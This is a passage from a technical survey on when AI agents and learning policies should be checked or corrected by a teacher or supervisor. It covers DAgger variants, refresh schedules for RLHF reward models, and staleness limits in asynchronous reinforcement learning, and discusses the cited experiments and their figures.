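Yan and colleagues tested a learned version of this policy in a simulated project where each mistake makes further mistakes more likely for a while. It scored higher than leaving either the person or the AI in control throughout. When the AI started, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if mistakes triggered others at half the standard strength, and 74% of the time at one and a half times the standard strength. With a larger penalty for each handoff, whoever started was in control for more of the time.

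The simulation assumes that the supervisor notices every mistake at once and that more checking never makes mistakes more likely, so it leaves out most of the harm described above. Its switches also happen after a random wait. With κ = 400 and a gain of 60 agent steps, the best switching rate for the invented agent is 0.025 per step. The average wait is then 40 steps, and there is a 22% chance that nobody has taken over within the escape time of 60 steps. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't cover.

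## How often to consult a costly teacher during training

The checks described so far leave the agent unchanged. During training, every update changes its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions. As updates accumulate, a teacher's feedback on an old policy applies less well to the current one. The teacher may be a person or a stronger model, and consulting either after every update usually costs too much.

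### Why small imitation errors add up

In imitation learning, a policy learns from records of what a teacher did, and these cover only the situations the teacher got into. After one mistake, the policy may face a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the teacher's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps.

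The square appears because there are T chances to go wrong, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. For example, if nobody checks the invented coding agent and it has a 0.001 chance of going wrong at each step, it spends about 107 steps of a 500-step task on a wrong course, on average. The bound allows up to 250. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be half a step.

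Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the policy attempt the task itself. The teacher then states what it would have done in each situation the policy reached. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The policy thus gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the bound on the extra cost falls to

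u · T · ε

Here ε is the error rate in the policy's own situations, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can always repair a mistake with 5 extra steps, the invented agent's 500-step task loses at most 2.5 steps on average. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

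Errors can grow faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially with task length, even when the machine is stable on its own, because the machine and an imperfect policy can form an unstable loop. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this, but errors seem to compound less when actions are discrete, as a language model's tokens are.

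Language-model agents still drift from their teachers' demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared embeddings of agents' runs and found that this drift worsened as a run went on. To reduce it, the paper had the student model start a coding task and an expert model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied DAgger to students with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion, and collected a new batch of runs in every round.

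In imitation learning, unlike in the control theory loop, the teacher's answer for a given situation stays correct after the policy changes, though the policy may no longer get into that situation. Consulting the teacher late therefore wastes training time, but there is no maximum interval between consultations.

### Spending a limited number of teacher calls

DAgger asks for an answer in every situation, which few human teachers have time to give. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use a trigger instead. The robot hands control to a person when either of two signals crosses its threshold:

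- *Novelty* is the disagreement between several policies that learned from different samples of the same demonstrations.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal from its present state.

The developer sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The person hands back control only when the risk is below its median and the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's own, which again keeps control from switching back and forth.

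In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method started from 30 demonstrations, and the methods with a teacher then ran for 10,000 steps. The last two columns are averages over successful training runs.

| Who or what calls the teacher | Successes in 100 attempts alone | Handovers per run | Teacher actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (extra demonstrations instead) | 24 | – | – |
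| The person, who watches throughout | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| Novelty only | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| Novelty or risk | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

The combined trigger did better than a person who chose when to step in, but it also collected more than twice as much teaching per run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The extra teaching can't explain the whole gain, though, because the risk signal alone collected nearly as much as the combined trigger and did worse than the person.

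The budget limits the number of handovers, but the teacher's time also depends on how long each one lasts. By the figures in the table, and not counting the effort of watching, each handover must waste more than about 38 steps before the combined trigger takes less of the teacher's time than letting the teacher choose when to step in. The trigger also used nearly twice its budget, calling the teacher at 1.15% of steps for novelty and 0.79% for risk, because each signal had its own 1% allowance.

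The trigger was most useful when one person looked after several robots. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With the combined trigger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best method.

Recent work has mostly tried other signals for when to call the teacher. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses reachability analysis, a control-theory method for calculating which states a system can reach. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to score a robot's progress and calls the teacher when the model detects a failure. For web agents, *When and What to Teach* (2026) uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve the current problem. Whether the expert can help also matters at run time, where a failure score alone couldn't show which runs an expert could rescue.

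Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, examine when the teacher should take over. If the takeover is too early, the teacher spends time demonstrating things the robot can already do. If it is too late, the recording misses the part that the robot needed to see. Their trigger fires when the robot's internal features look unlike those from successful demonstrations, and the teacher's first few actions then adjust the threshold:

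new threshold = old threshold · e^(−βy)

If the teacher begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the call came too late, so y is 1 and the threshold falls. If the robot would have done the same as the teacher, the call came too early, so y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise y is 0. The threshold settles where late and early calls are equally common. This rule can't correct a threshold that starts too high for the trigger ever to fire, because runs without a call leave the threshold unchanged.

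On 11 simulated tasks, Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of teacher actions, which removes the main doubt about the ring experiment. Their method led to higher success after training in most settings, so the timing of teaching seems to matter as well as the amount.

### When a learned reward stops matching the real one

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model* that scores new answers in their place. The language model, or policy, then learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model guides the policy between human checks, but it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like the ones people compared.

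In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when GPT-3 policies are trained against a learned reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained policies against those smaller models. The true score first rose and then fell, even while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

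They measured how far a policy had moved by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. With d as the square root of the KL between the starting policy and the current one, the true score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy is back at its starting score, and all the benefit of training is gone.

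Gao and colleagues also calculated what refreshing the reward model should bring. If k reward models in turn each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, the final score rises by

β · d · ln k

At the distance where a single reward model no longer gives any benefit, two would give 1.9 times the single model's peak score, and four would give 3.8 times. Each doubling of k, the number of reward models, adds the same amount to the score but requires twice as many new models as the doubling before it. If each refresh costs c, in the same units as the score, the best distance between refreshes is c/β. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across refreshes. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when refreshes are very close together.

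This makes distance a natural trigger for new feedback. A program can estimate the KL from the two policies' probabilities without human input, and request new comparisons when the policy has moved too far from the one people last judged. This distance resembles the gap in Tabuada's trigger, which also measures change since the last check. The true scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which supports using it as a trigger.

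The distance has to be calibrated for each training method, though. Choosing the best of several answers raised the true score with far less KL than reinforcement learning did, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot without moving the policy far. Without a penalty on distance, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew at a roughly constant rate. A distance trigger would then fire at nearly equal intervals, like a fixed schedule, and would help mainly when the speed of learning changes.

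### Experiments with repeated refreshes

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated reward model updates on a policy with 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each of four rounds, a larger model stood in for humans and compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then retrained the reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

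In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from their original state each round kept a positive true score even at high KL. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, though this also gave it more data each round. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so fresh feedback helped by itself. Most versions gained little after the third round.

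Restarting the policy was important. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its answers becoming less varied. An updated reward model can therefore come too late to help a policy, although a developer can return to a saved earlier copy.

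In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated human.

| Schedule | When the reward model and the policy change |
|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the comparisons |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons), with retraining from scratch |
| Online | After every batch of 64 comparisons |
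| Online with exploration | After every batch, and the reward model's uncertainty guides which answers to compare |

The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. The periodic schedule would not have made its first refresh by that point. Frequent updates account for only part of this tenfold reduction, since the method also chooses its comparisons more carefully. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods improve the periodic schedule, but each retraining uses all the comparisons so far, so halving the period nearly doubles the training work. Small updates after every batch avoid this extra work, but they don't guarantee stability. Earlier online methods also collapsed after a while, which this method prevented by adding a small positive constant to every learning signal.

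Refreshing isn't always necessary. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge scored 25,600 answers that a changing policy gave to questions with known solutions. Its average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), models learned to predict their own behaviour, so the correct labels changed as the models did, but refreshing the labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps brought no clear benefit. Before a full refresh, a developer could ask people to judge a small sample of the latest answers and check whether the reward model's scores still match their judgments.

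Updating a reward model during training is only partly like feedback control. Between updates, the reward model stays fixed and the policy drifts away from its guidance, as a ship drifts off course between position checks. But a new reward model doesn't measure the drift and push the policy back, and in Gao and colleagues' formula, longer intervals between updates lower the score only gradually.

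### Training on samples from older versions

When a program can mark the answers, as in mathematics, marking takes little processor time. Keeping the answers current takes more. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, some processors generate answers while others update the policy, and many sit idle if updates have to wait for the longest answer in each batch. Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting the policy learn from answers that older versions generated. The staleness of an answer is the number of updates between the version that generated it and the version that learns from it.

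Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, limit staleness by controlling how many answers the system may start. If B is the batch size, i the number of updates so far and η the staleness limit, the total number of answers N must satisfy

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, with batches of 100 and a limit of 4, the system may have started at most 1,500 answers after 10 updates, which have used 1,000 of them.

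They also correct for staleness by weighting each sample by how likely a recent version is to produce it, compared with the version that did. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 250 training steps. Without stale samples, it scored 42.0.

| Staleness limit (updates) | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|
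| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the correction, limits up to 8 lower the score by at most about one point. In a comparison of complete systems, asynchronous training reached about the same score in 14.8 hours instead of 41.0. Each figure comes from a single run, which may explain why a limit of 4 without correction did worse than no limit.

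Later methods tolerate older samples. In *GAC* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.7% on seven benchmarks at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% without staleness. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower, and uncorrected training collapsed at a staleness of 32. *Stale but Stable* (2026) limits updates more tightly for samples that seem stalest and treats the rest as usual. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits to be used. An overseer's advice goes stale in the same two ways when checks queue up.

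Training logs can make stale answers look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), answers with no staleness were right 58.9% of the time, and those one update old were right 55.6% of the time. The gap nearly disappeared among equally difficult problems. It had arisen because hard problems need longer answers, which more often finish after an update. The stale answers were therefore about as accurate as the others, but learning from them could still do harm.

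Software errors can also distort the results. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, sent new weights to the answer generator only every 96 updates in a run of 100. A method meant to limit the effect of stale samples peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy and then fell to between 10% and 28%. The limit never took effect because the software compared the policy with itself instead of with the version that wrote the answers. With a working correction, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%. The error was visible in the log, which recorded exactly zero limited updates throughout.

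### A measured maximum interval

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, come closest to measuring a maximum interval like those in control theory. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems without correcting for staleness. They varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, and how often the answer generator received new weights. The results were the same for both models.

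| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Stability depends on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. In longer runs, the limit on this product was between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ the generator needs new weights at least every 26 to 32 updates. In the simple unstable system, the maximum interval was likewise inversely proportional to the rate at which deviations grew.

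The mechanism is similar too. The difference between the policy being trained and the policy generating the data grows with every update and drops to zero at each refresh. If the resulting error pushes the trained policy further in the direction it has already moved, the drift sustains itself. The theory can describe this because the state, unlike a coding agent's log, is a list of numerical weights, so anyone can calculate the distance between two states.

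The limit doesn't transfer from one set-up to another. Pan's uncorrected runs with a refresh every 64 updates had a product about 40 times the Llama limit, yet they were at 74% to 78% after 100 updates. Pan used a different model and easier problems. Song and colleagues therefore recommend a few short runs to find the limit for each set-up. They also warn that lowering the learning rate may only postpone a collapse, since an unstable run can improve for hundreds of updates before it collapses.

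The similarity between successive update directions was studied as a warning sign, but it would be hard to use as a trigger for a refresh. In runs close to the limit, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the time of the collapse. The learning rate is a better basis for the refresh interval because a developer knows it in advance.
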